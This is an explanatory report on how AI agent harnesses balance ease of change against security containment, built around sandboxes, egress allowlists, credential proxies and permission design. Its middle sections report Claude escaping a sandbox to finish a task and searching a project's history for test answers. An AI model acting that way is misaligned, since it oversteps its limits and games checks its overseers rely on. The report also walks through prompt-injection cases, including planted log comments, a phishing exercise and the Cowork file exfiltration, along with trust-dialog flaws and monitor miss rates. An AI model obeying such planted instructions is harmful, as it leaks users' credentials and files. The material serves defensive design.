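# Ease of Change versus Security Containment in AI Agent Architectures

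## AI agents, the software around them, and the two goals that conflict

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools such as a command shell, files or web services to carry out a task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and test software this way, and agents for other kinds of work increasingly follow the same pattern. For example, *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that looks up an account by writing and running a database query.

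People who build agent systems want modifiability, which is how easily, quickly and safely developers can change a system. A new tool, software package, model or permission can make an agent more useful the same day if it is easy to add. The same people also want containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach or damage, whatever it tries to do. These goals often conflict. Many additions give the agent access to more, and developers may have to adjust the limits on its access before an addition works.

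### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. A program on the developer's machine first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the agent's network access and writable folders, the current directory, and finally the request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

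The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool might be the shell, and the argument a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. It stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

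That program is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its state and applies its permissions. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad loop in the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The model only produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into action. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) argues that this makes the harness the natural place to put controls. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness's developers have to decide: which tools the model can call, what each tool may do, where commands run and when a person must approve an action.

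Much of the change in an agent system also happens in the harness, because companies can change its code much faster than they retrain models. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, because the update may change the tools, the handling of the prompt or the rule for when the loop ends.

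Users usually add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent named tools, such as "run this query" or "fetch this bug report". The server can run on the developer's machine or somebody else's.

### Parts that deserve different trust

Ubl and Arora, who write for the cloud company Vercel, divide an agent system into parts by how much its owner can trust each one. Developers wrote and reviewed the harness, so they can trust it as they would any other back-end service. The model-driven agent inside it is less predictable, and outsiders can influence it through what it reads. The system also holds credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and keys for logging in to other machines. The code the agent generates is the hardest part to reason about, since it can do anything the programming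 language allows. The files and machines the system runs on need protection from both the agent and its code.

Ubl and Arora say that by default these parts all share one level of access today, so a script the agent has just written can read the same keys as the harness. They work for Vercel, which sells sandboxes and so has an interest in this claim, but Anthropic confirms in its documentation that the sandbox in Claude Code is off until the user turns it on. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined 70 public agent projects and found that intermediate levels of isolation were common. The two accounts are compatible, because a project can include isolation that its users never turn on.

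### Prompt injection and the three sources of harm

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material for its task and wrongly obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

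Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by making the database treat certain input strictly as data. Language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it distinguishes instructions from content. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and should put more effort into limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

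The worst outcome with a CV scorer is probably a wasted interview, but an agent with a shell can do more harm. Ubl and Arora imagine one that reads a server log while tracking down a fault. An attacker has planted a comment in the log, disguised as a diagnostic step, that tells the reader to send the machine's login key and cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent writes and runs a script that sends them. Because of this risk, *Authority Is Not a String* treats the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the user's private settings as trusted, and anything from the project's files or command output as untrusted. Since the model reads both kinds of input together, the harness should treat every tool call as an untrusted request.

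Attackers are only one source of harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates three:

- user misuse, whether malicious or careless, such as running a destructive command without understanding it;
- model misbehaviour, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for;
- outside attackers, who work through tools, files or the network.

Anthropic's examples of misbehaviour come from its own models. Claude has escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company does not expect better models to remove this risk. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

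One incident shows how the sources can overlap. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, in an authorised exercise, tricked a colleague into pasting a ready-made prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with a request to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The user meant no harm and the model was following its user, so a filter for strange instructions would have had little to detect. A rule that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outgoing message, would have worked whatever the cause. This is the main argument for containment over supervision, in which a person or a second model watches and approves the agent's actions. Containment limits the blast radius, which is the most damage one failure can do given what the failed component can reach.

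### The common boundaries

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent's commands or generated code run. The lightest common kind is a process sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program, and any program it starts, can read, write or contact. Anthropic's Claude Code applies this to shell commands. By default, these commands can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and Claude Code normally prompts the developer the first time a command needs a new network domain.

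A container packages a working environment with its own files, processes and network rules, but it uses the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. If a developer puts the entire harness in a container, the container isolates the harness's file tools and locally run MCP servers as well as its shell commands. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer and has its own kernel, which gives stronger separation than a container or a process sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as minimal or low for the process sandbox, medium or more for a container and high for a virtual machine.

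An egress allowlist is a form of egress control that lists the outside network destinations a sandbox may contact; the network layer blocks the rest. Developers can combine it with any of the sandboxes above. Coding agents need to download packages, so vendors supply ready-made lists. The list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70 domains, including the main public package registries. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains for anything else may take some trial and error.

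### Two changes by this afternoon

Suppose a team of 50 engineers maintains a coding agent for its own use. One developer wants to add two things by this afternoon: a database tool, so that the agent can look at real records when it investigates a bug, and a new software package that the agent needs for the fix.

With no boundaries, both take minutes. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* gives a single command that registers an MCP server and passes it the password. Another option writes the server's configuration to a project file, which the developer commits so that everyone on the team gets the tool. Claude Code prompts each engineer to approve the server in an interactive session, but unattended runs load it without approval. The agent installs the package by running a command. By mid-afternoon, up to 50 people's agents may be able to do anything to the database that the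 password permits, and the package's code runs with the full access of whoever installed it.

Attackers have already used both packages and add-ons to the agent itself to deliver malicious code. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers have published eight malicious packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript, since August 2023, and that developers have downloaded them 40,000 times. In November, someone placed a fake Claude Code extension on the marketplace of Cursor, a rival coding tool, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The extension surveyed the host machine and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider in.

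Agents also choose packages on their own, not always well. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, and counted how often they declared an out-of-date version of a package. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Old versions can contain security holes that later releases have fixed. Both agents declared out-of-date versions in every run that involved GitHub Actions, where they wrote version numbers from memory, but in none that involved npm, where the install command usually looks up the latest release. Stale versions are therefore a minor concern for JavaScript packages. If an agent invents a package name, however, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it.

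Adding a process sandbox inconveniences the developer very little. The install command may trigger one prompt for the registry's domain, and perhaps a second if the package has to write outside the project folder. The sandbox prevents a malicious install script from altering the rest of the machine or sending what it finds to an unapproved address. The database tool causes no delay, but only because the sandbox does not cover it. Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside the process sandbox, with the user's full access, and Bolin reports that Codex does not sandbox them either.

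A container covers the tool, but the developer has to add the package to the shared environment, open the firewall to the database's address and supply the password inside the container. The tool can then no longer read the other files and keys on the laptop. It can still misuse the database, and any data the agent reads can leave through any open network route.

A virtual machine requires the same work and may add another problem, because a database on the developer's own computer is outside it. Anthropic ran into this with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Tool servers that had to interact with local databases could not run inside the virtual machine. Partly for that reason, the company moved all local tool servers out of it. This favored ease of change over containment, because the virtual machine no longer isolates those tools and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

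An egress allowlist affects the two requests differently. The public package needs no change to the list, because its registry is already on it. A malicious package could therefore still be downloaded, but the list would stop its code from contacting any server not on the list. In the cloud version of Codex, the developer would put the package in a setup script, which runs with network access before the agent starts. Codex then removes the stored secrets, and the agent works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This works for the package but not for the database tool, whose password would be gone before the agent could run a query.

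Other controls work through people and permissions. For its hosted agent, Copilot, GitHub splits the job among several roles. A repository administrator saves the database password as a secret. An organisation owner must already have allowed MCP servers. The developer writes the setup file for the package, and if the package is private, an organisation administrator grants the repository access to it. Each step is short, but waiting for three other people could easily use up the afternoon. The process gives the team a second look before the agent gains new access. This is the team's main chance to check, because GitHub warns that Copilot will use a configured server's tools without asking again. The firewall would not catch a mistake here, since GitHub does not apply it to MCP servers or setup steps.

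A narrower remedy is to give the tool a database account that can read but not write, which takes one more request to whoever runs the database. This prevents deletion and corruption through the tool, whether the cause is a careless colleague, a misbehaving model or a planted instruction, but the agent could still leak what it reads. Anthropic believes a team can deploy an agent with read-only access far more widely than one that writes to a live system.

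So the delay a boundary imposes is a poor measure of the protection it gives. The public package passes most of these controls almost unnoticed, although malicious packages sit in the same registry. The database tool passes through a process sandbox that does nothing to restrain it, and is then delayed for hours elsewhere, awaiting a permission that a read-only account would have made much less dangerous. A team that slowed every change equally would waste effort on some and under-protect others. The team needs to know which changes to slow, by how much, and how much that would reduce expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause.

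## What it means for an agent system to be easy to change

Most of the cost of a typical software system comes after its first release, according to *Software Architecture in Practice* (Bass, Clements and Kazman, 2021). Architects therefore treat ease of change as a quality they can specify and test, much like speed. *Quality Attribute Scenarios in Practice* (2003), a section of an earlier edition, defines modifiability as the cost of change and covers what can change, when, and who changes it. A developer may edit source code before a release, an administrator may alter a setting during installation, and a user may change one while the system runs. The cost is the time and money spent designing, implementing, testing and deploying the change.

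*System Quality Attributes*, from the same edition, calls it meaningless to say simply that a system is modifiable, because every system is easy to change in some ways and hard in others. For example, the 50-engineer team's coding agent, running behind an egress allowlist, can install a public package in minutes, but adding a database tool may take all afternoon.

### A scenario the team can test

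The textbook's remedy is to describe each expected change as a scenario with six parts, the last of which is a measure. In its own example, a developer wants to change the user interface, and making and testing the change takes less than three hours and has no side effects. For the database tool, the team might write this:

| Part | Database tool |
|---|---|
| Source | A developer on the team |
| Stimulus | Wants the agent to look up real records when it investigates a bug |
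| Artifact | The agent's shared tool settings |
| Environment | A working day, with the agent in use and no new release of the harness |
| Response | The developer adds the tool, tests it, obtains any approval and makes it available to all 50 engineers |
| Measure | Under four hours; one file changed; no other tool behaves differently; the agent gains read access to two named tables and nothing else |

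The measure includes the limit on access because the textbook counts a change's effect on other qualities as part of its cost. Without boundaries, the developer easily meets the time limit but exceeds the access limit, since the agent can now do anything the password permits. If four people must approve the change, the developer may stay within the access limit but miss the time limit. Architects can also use such scenarios to compare whole designs.

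Coding agents are changing which of these steps takes the most effort. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) argues that agents make changes easy to write, while people's capacity to verify them and accept the remaining risk stays limited. In the paper's example, an order system has to separate orders the customer cancelled from orders that expired unpaid. An agent can quickly update the code everywhere, but somebody still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the deadline. The paper offers a theory and no data, but if it is right, a team that times only the editing will overestimate how easy its system is to change.

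### Usability, capability and autonomy

People often complain that a sandbox makes an agent "less flexible", but they may be referring to usability rather than modifiability. Usability is how easily a user gets a task done. A permission prompt in the middle of a task harms usability, but it does not make a new tool harder to add.

Ease of change is different from capability, which is the range of tasks the agent can do. Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. Anthropic acknowledges that this keeps the damage small but also limits what Claude can do there. The limit would remain even if Anthropic's developers could reconfigure the container in seconds.

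Autonomy is how much the agent does without asking a person, and it can rise while modifiability falls. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action. An engineer who uses it is interrupted less often but has more to set up when the agent needs a database. Fewer prompts would improve usability, wider access would improve capability, and an easier way to add tools would improve modifiability.

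### Coupling, cohesion and deferred binding

Bachmann, Bass and Nord (2007), in *Modifiability Tactics*, a report for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, explain the main techniques through a simple cost model. Coupling is the probability that a change to one part forces a change to another. The average cost of changing part A is then the cost of A itself plus the cost of whatever the change spreads to. Leaving out longer chains, this is:

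cost of changing A = c(A) + Σ p(A→B) × c(B)

Here c is the effort of changing one part, p(A→B) is the coupling from A to B, and the sum runs over all the other parts. Suppose it takes an hour to change how the database tool returns its results, and three other parts of the harness read those results directly. Each has a 50% chance of needing a fix, which would take two hours. The expected time is 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 4 hours. If the team puts a fixed output format in front of the tool and the probability drops to 10%, the expected time falls to 1.6 hours.

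Cohesion means keeping together the things that change together. If a tool's code, its description for the model, and its permission rule are in three places, every change to the tool requires three edits, and somebody will eventually forget one.

Deferred binding means leaving a choice until the system is configured or running. arc42's *Defer Binding* lists when a choice can be made, from earliest to latest: in the source code, at build time, at installation, at start-up or during operation. Changing a choice fixed in the source code requires an edit, a rebuild and a new release, while changing one left until later may only require editing a line in a settings file.

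All three techniques apply to the parts of an agent system that developers change most:

| | Lower coupling | Higher cohesion | Deferred binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The harness calls every tool through the same interface | Each tool's code, description and permission rule sit together | The harness loads tools from a settings file or an MCP server |
| Prompts | Prompts name tools but leave out how they work | One file holds the instructions for one kind of task | The agent reads a project's instructions when a session starts |
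| Models | An adapter converts each vendor's format into a common one | Workarounds for a model sit in its adapter | A setting selects the model for each session |
| Packages | The harness keeps its own packages apart from the project's | One file lists the project's packages and versions | The agent installs packages during a task |
| Permissions | Tools consult one policy component | All the rules for one resource sit together | The policy grants access for a task and then withdraws it |

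According to the *Modifiability Tactics* section of the textbook's 2003 edition, none of these techniques necessarily stops a change of meaning from spreading. This limit matters for agents because a new model may accept exactly the same request as the old one but interpret an instruction differently. The adapter reduces the swap to a one-line edit, but most of the work is retesting the prompts and tools, which the team still has to do.

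### How 70 projects add tools

Hu sorted 70 agent projects by how a tool gets into the system, putting each project in one category:

| Category | How a tool gets in | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Developers write it into the source code | 8 | 11.4% |
| Registry | Code adds it to a list with an explicit call | 24 | 34.3% |
| Decorator | A marker on a function registers it | 7 | 10.0% |
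| Declarative | A configuration file or special language defines it | 6 | 8.6% |
| MCP-first | The harness discovers it through MCP | 10 | 14.3% |
| Plugin ecosystem | It loads as a plugin with its own version and dependencies | 7 | 10.0% |
| Enterprise | It joins under central security, version and policy controls | 6 | 8.6% |
| Delegation | An outside service or another agent supplies it | 2 | 2.9% |

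Because MCP is a shared standard, developers don't have to write new harness code for each tool. The MCP-first and plugin categories together account for about a quarter of the projects, but more of them can load outside tools. For example, Hu classifies Claude Code as an enterprise system, although it connects to MCP servers.

Registries are the most common design. Hu infers that many projects organise their tools internally before opening up to outsiders, although a single snapshot from March 2026 cannot show what came first. AI agents helped to read the code, but Hu's categories look fairly dependable, since researchers who rechecked 15 projects initially agreed on 94% of the entries. Of the 70 projects, 67 are open source, and closed commercial systems may differ.

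Another of Hu's results deserves less weight. MCP-first projects scored higher than registry projects on tool discovery, and Hu reports a "support" of 0.62 for this pairing. Hu defines support as the share of all projects with both features. Only 14.3% of the projects are MCP-first, so the correct figure cannot be higher than 0.143.

Hu argues that a system open to any new tool needs clearer limits on what tools can do, and more credible approval and auditing. Projects do not reliably add these as they become more powerful. Some give the agent considerable power with only modest oversight, and 17% have no isolation.

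### Late loading skips the review

Deferred binding saves money by removing steps from later changes. Bachmann and colleagues assume that a later change costs less if the system has been suitably prepared, because a change made while the system runs needs no testing or deployment of its own. They leave out the cost of the preparation. The textbook's section on tactics mentions the extra infrastructure required, and arc42 adds that a mistyped setting may cause a failure when it is first used, whereas the same mistake in the source code would have stopped the build.

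Skipping testing and deployment is a problem for containment because that is when a colleague reads the code and a scanner checks it. Before release, the team can test the mechanism that loads plugins, but not a plugin that someone writes six months later. Ease of change and containment conflict most directly here, since the feature that makes a change easy also removes the steps in which it would be checked.

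Reviewing a tool at installation helps if the tool stays the same afterwards. Anthropic points out that a team can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. The team may therefore be using a version it never approved.

Agents also load text while they work, and that text can steer them much as code steers an ordinary program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares the instructions an agent encounters during a task with the scripts a web page loads while it is open. A browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it to a frame with few rights. An agent often cannot tell where an instruction came from, and the available methods of confining the instruction inside the model work only some of the time. Refusing all new instructions would be safe, but the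 agent could not follow a project's own guide or the description of a new tool.

### The Claude Code settings flaws

Claude Code shares a team's settings through a file inside the project, much as it shares tool servers. Anyone who can commit changes to the project can also edit that file. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, who work for the security company Check Point, found three ways to abuse it:

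- **Hooks.** These are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to format a file after each edit. The researchers wrote one that opened the calculator at start-up. It ran as soon as they clicked "Yes, proceed" in the dialog about trusting the folder, although the dialog had implied that Claude Code would ask before executing anything.
- **Tool servers.** Two settings approve a project's MCP servers automatically. With either of them in the project's file, Claude Code ran the researchers' command while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer.
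- **The model's address.** Another setting redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to a server of the researchers' choice. The first requests, each carrying the user's API key, left before the user had answered the dialog. With that key, an attacker could also read and delete files that colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

A hook that downloads malware would have worked as well as one that opens a calculator. GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the public record of the tool-server flaw, lists no known exploitation.

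Anthropic fixed all three between August and December 2025. It rewrote the warning for hooks. For the other two, it made sure that no tool server starts and no request is sent until the user has agreed. Anthropic also describes a hook that ran before the trust prompt appeared, and it now recommends as a general rule that a program not read or run a project's configuration until the user has accepted that prompt.

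This repair leaves the system almost as easy to change as before. The settings still come with the project, and a new colleague gets them after one click. Much of the apparent conflict between security and ease of change came from steps happening in the wrong order, which developers could correct without giving up the feature.

However, the click approves whatever the folder contains without any review, and Donenfeld and Vanunu note that developers rarely check configuration files as carefully as code. The rule is also hard to apply everywhere, because developers must hold back every new source of late settings until the user agrees. According to GitLab's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025), published that November, running the package manager Yarn just to check its version could execute code named in the project's Yarn configuration before the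 user had accepted the risk. Those settings belonged to Yarn, not Claude Code. In March 2026, an advisory in the vulnerability database OSV (2026) described another flaw, which could put a user into a permissive mode without showing the trust prompt.

### The argument that isolation is only good modularity

An architect might reply that the conflict is an illusion, caused by poor design. The argument runs as follows:

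1. A system is easy to change when its parts interact only through narrow, stable interfaces.
2. An isolation boundary forces the parts to interact only through such interfaces.
3. Therefore, a team that isolates its agent is doing work that good design required anyway, and gives up no ease of change.

Bachmann and colleagues recommend restricting which parts of a system can communicate and placing intermediaries between them, solely to make the system easier to change. A security engineer would recommend the same. If the harness only sends commands to a sandbox and receives their output, the team can replace a process sandbox with a container without changing the prompts. If a proxy holds the database password, an administrator can change the password without modifying the agent.

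Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork also supports the argument. The whole agent originally ran inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left code execution inside. The agent can now respond when the machine fails to start and help find the fault, and Anthropic reports that the change had minimal effect on security. The company could make this change because the loop and the code it runs are separable.

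But the second premise treats two kinds of interface as one. An ordinary interface only has to make changes less likely to spread. It limits direct interaction between parts but probably not indirect effects, which is good enough when nobody is trying to exploit those effects. An interface on an isolation boundary has to withstand hostile use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares it to an operating system's kernel, which must safely handle any request a malicious program makes.

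Cowork's egress allowlist had to permit traffic to Anthropic's own API, because the product cannot work without it. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. A single approved destination is about as narrow as an interface gets, but this one gave access to every function behind it. Anthropic had to add a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. Anyone who widens such an interface has to consider how an attacker might use the addition, which ordinary modular design does not require.

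Isolation can even increase coupling. Before Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine, updates to the machine caused brittle dependency problems for the servers, although nobody had changed the tools. Isolating the servers inside the virtual machine had made them depend on it.

The first premise also has a weakness, because interfaces stay stable only if architects foresee future changes. The textbook's section on tactics acknowledges that nobody can anticipate them all. This is less of a problem for a phone app, which does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance. But a user gives an agent new tasks in ordinary language, and a task may change as the agent works. Whoever wrote the container's firewall rules for the 50-engineer team had no reason to consider database access. In a merely modular system, a developer who needs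 unforeseen access can write the call immediately and clean up the code later. An enforced boundary blocks the call, as it should, until someone with authority changes the rule.

Whether isolation makes a system easier or harder to change overall depends on what share of changes cross the boundary. Suppose clean separation saves half an hour on each change that stays on one side, and enforcement adds four hours to each change that crosses. The savings and delays cancel out if one change in nine crosses, and the system becomes harder to change if more do.

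Even this overstates the benefit of isolation, because the team could get most of the half-hour from modular design without enforcement. Enforcement keeps the system easy to change by preventing shortcuts that would tangle the parts together again. The team can estimate its own proportion by counting how many of last year's changes needed a new network destination, credential or folder.

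## What containment means and how strong a boundary can be

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and supervision have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage keeps growing because companies give more capable agents more access. Developers at Anthropic now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have ruled out a year earlier.

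Containment limits the damage an agent can do, whatever it tries. Its effectiveness depends as much on what developers leave inside the boundary as on how strong the boundary is.

### Containment, supervision and training

Training makes a model less likely to do harm. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time, the success rate was 5–6%. The higher figure is more useful because real attackers can usually try again.

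Supervision fails in other ways. People tire of permission prompts and stop reading them. Models also miss things. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves commands, and it lets through about one in six of the actions that overstep the task.

Both methods need a person or a model to recognise that an action is harmful. Anthropic's phishing exercise defeated both because the company's model-level defences judge an action by what the user wants, and the user had pasted in the request. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent out the credentials. Claude failed in 24 of 25 attempts, but the exercise repeated one prompt, so this rate does not estimate how often phishing works in general. A blocked network route, however, does not depend on anyone judging what the user or the model intended.

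*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* turns this into a general rule that developers should treat the model as untrusted and assume nothing about whether it is honest, mistaken or manipulated. Protection comes from a reference monitor, ordinary software that checks each request against a fixed policy and permits or refuses it. The monitor must check every request, because the agent could bypass it through any unchecked route. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor or its policy, and the policy should grant only what the task requires. Claude Code once broke this last requirement by letting a network diagnostic command run without approval, so hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent use the command to send out secret keys.

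Containment holds whatever the agent intends, but only if developers build it correctly. An instruction in the prompt not to read the credentials file is not containment, because it works only when the model obeys. Nor is a second model that judges each request, since an attacker can try to fool that model too. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the research in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and also conclude that developers should enforce boundaries through the system's structure rather than through prompts. They identify five places that need a boundary: between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the system and the outside content it reads.

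A fixed policy helps teams that change their systems often. If a team removes a permission and the monitor works, everything the policy blocked before stays blocked. Teams have no such assurance when they retrain or replace a model, so they have to test its behaviour again.

Containment cannot prevent harm from actions that the policy permits. If the 50-engineer team gives its agent a database account with write access, the agent can delete every record without crossing a boundary. Only training and supervision protect against harm inside the boundary, which is why Anthropic uses them as well as containment. Anthropic recommends designing the containment first and then steering the model's behaviour within it.

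### Five architectures, from weakest to strongest

Ubl and Arora describe five ways to arrange an agent's harness, its credentials and the code it generates. Suppose that an attacker has planted an instruction and the agent has written harmful code as a result. How much the code can do depends on the arrangement:

| Architecture | What the harmful code can still reach |
|---|---|
| Everything in one security context | Every file, credential and service available to the machine; it can copy the credentials for use elsewhere |
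| One context, with a proxy that adds credentials | Every file and service available to the machine; it can use the proxy's credentials while it runs but cannot copy them |
| Harness and code in one shared sandbox | Everything in the sandbox, including the harness's credentials, but not the rest of the machine |
| Harness and code in separate sandboxes | The files in its own sandbox and any credentials placed there for it, but not the harness's credentials |
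| Separate sandboxes, with a proxy that adds credentials | The files in its own sandbox; it can use the proxy's credentials while it runs but cannot copy them |

The proxy is a program outside the boundary that handles network traffic. When a request leaves for an approved service, the proxy adds the password or token, so the generated code never has access to it. An attacker can still make unwanted requests during the session but cannot steal the credential and use it later. A team can add a proxy without rearranging anything else, which makes it one of the easier improvements. Vercel's version inserts credentials into the headers of web requests, so it would not hide an ordinary database password.

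The proxy and the shared sandbox protect different things, and neither is clearly stronger. With only a proxy, harmful code can wipe a developer's laptop but cannot copy the keys that the proxy holds. A shared sandbox alone protects the laptop, but the code can read any keys the harness keeps in the sandbox. Strengthening the sandbox's boundary would not protect those keys, because the code is already inside it.

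Anthropic learned this with Managed Agents, its service for running customers' agents. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company at first put the harness, session records, generated code and credentials in a single container. A prompt injection then only had to get Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens found there, an attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

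Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where generated code cannot reach them. It judged that the obvious remedy, giving each token fewer powers, was not enough, because the designer of a limited token has to guess what Claude could not do with it, and such guesses become outdated as models improve. For code repositories, the setup process uses the token to connect the sandbox to the repository, so the agent can then fetch and submit code without handling the token. For other tools, a proxy takes the credentials from a vault and makes the call without exposing them even to the harness.

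OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives developers similar advice. It recommends running agents in isolated compute such as virtual machines, allowing traffic only to approved addresses, and having a broker outside the sandbox add credentials to approved requests. One key stays inside, where generated code can read it, because the sandbox needs it to connect to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits that key to connecting environments, so a thief could not use it for anything else in the API. Anthropic decided not to rely on this kind of narrow token, although here it protects much less.

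The table covers generated code, but a manipulated agent can also call tools through the harness. Separate sandboxes do not stop a harmful tool call that the harness permits, so Ubl and Arora recommend making tools as narrow as possible. An agent that helps one customer should have a tool that can look up only that customer. If the tool accepts any customer's number, a planted instruction can make the agent look up a different customer.

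The order of the table also assumes that the harness has not been compromised. If an attacker takes it over, the credentials it holds are exposed in all of these designs. Keeping credentials away from the harness, as Managed Agents does, reduces this risk but adds another service to build and maintain.

### What 70 projects use

Hu recorded the kind of isolation in each of the 70 agent projects:

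| Isolation | Meaning | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tools run directly on the host with full privileges | 17% |
| Process | Commands run in separate processes with basic resource limits | 45% |
| Container | Commands run in a container with file and network controls | 31% |
| WebAssembly | Code runs in a restricted environment that grants it specific capabilities | 7% |

The largest group of projects uses process isolation, which Hu describes as only a partial separation. A program with a limit on its memory or running time can usually still read the user's files. Process isolation of this kind is weaker than the process sandbox in Claude Code, where the operating system also restricts access to files and the network. About 62% of the projects therefore have either no isolation or a kind that may do little against stolen credentials.

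Hu's study has no category for virtual machines, so it cannot show how common they are. It also does not distinguish containers that hold the harness's keys from those that don't, so some of the 31% may have a good container with the most valuable things inside it.

### Three products, three boundaries

Anthropic has built three different boundaries for three groups of users. Anthropic compares them by the overhead of isolation, how much they rely on the user and the blast radius:

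| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine, with approvals | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
| Isolation overhead | Starting a container | Very little delay | Booting a full virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user | None | The user must understand shell commands | None |
| Blast radius | The container | The local project folder | The folders the user attaches |

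The differences follow from who uses each product. A developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, so Claude Code can prompt for approval. Cowork's users do office work, and Anthropic does not expect them to evaluate a command that finds and deletes files. It therefore gave them a boundary that does not depend on their judgement, and accepted a slower startup.

For Claude Code, the table makes the blast radius look smaller than it can be. The sandbox limits where commands can write, but they can read any file the user's account can open unless an administrator blocks this, according to Anthropic's security documentation for the government edition. With that default, a sandboxed command could have read the credentials file in the phishing exercise, and only the network rule would have kept the file from reaching the attacker.

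Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can get a command run without protection. Users of the government edition can exempt particular commands in a settings file, and on Windows its coding sessions have no operating-system sandbox. These exceptions keep the tool usable when a command doesn't work inside the sandbox, but they make the boundary depend partly on the user's choices.

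Originally, no component outside Cowork's virtual machine could grant an exception to its isolation. Two of the six isolation mechanisms were outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they would have remained in place even if the agent had taken full control of that system.

The virtual machine has confined less since Anthropic moved the agent loop out of it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, it confines shell commands and the code Claude writes. File tools, web fetches and local plugin servers run directly on the user's device, where the application checks permissions itself. A mistake in the application's checks on its file tools could now expose other files on the device that the virtual machine would previously have protected.

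Describing Cowork's reliance on its users as "none" is also an understatement. Users decide which folders to attach, and if an employee attaches a folder containing everything, everything is at risk. Cowork offers read-only access and a mode that allows changes but not deletion, which can reduce the damage if somebody chooses them.

The comparison has changed in other ways since Anthropic published it. In its guide for business customers, Anthropic says that Cowork sessions can now run either on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers. It also says that the virtual machine's isolation hid the agent's activity from the security software companies install on laptops to detect attacks, and that administrators can now run this software inside the virtual machine. This option is in trial for macOS and Windows and does not cover sessions on Anthropic's servers.

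### An approved destination can still leak data

In the Cowork leak, Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account without breaking the sandbox. Cowork's egress proxy let the traffic through, as its developers had intended, because Anthropic's own API was on the allowlist. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company PromptArmor with discovering the leak.

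Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function the domain offers, because the list filters only by address and so allows file uploads as well as requests to run the model. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places to contact.

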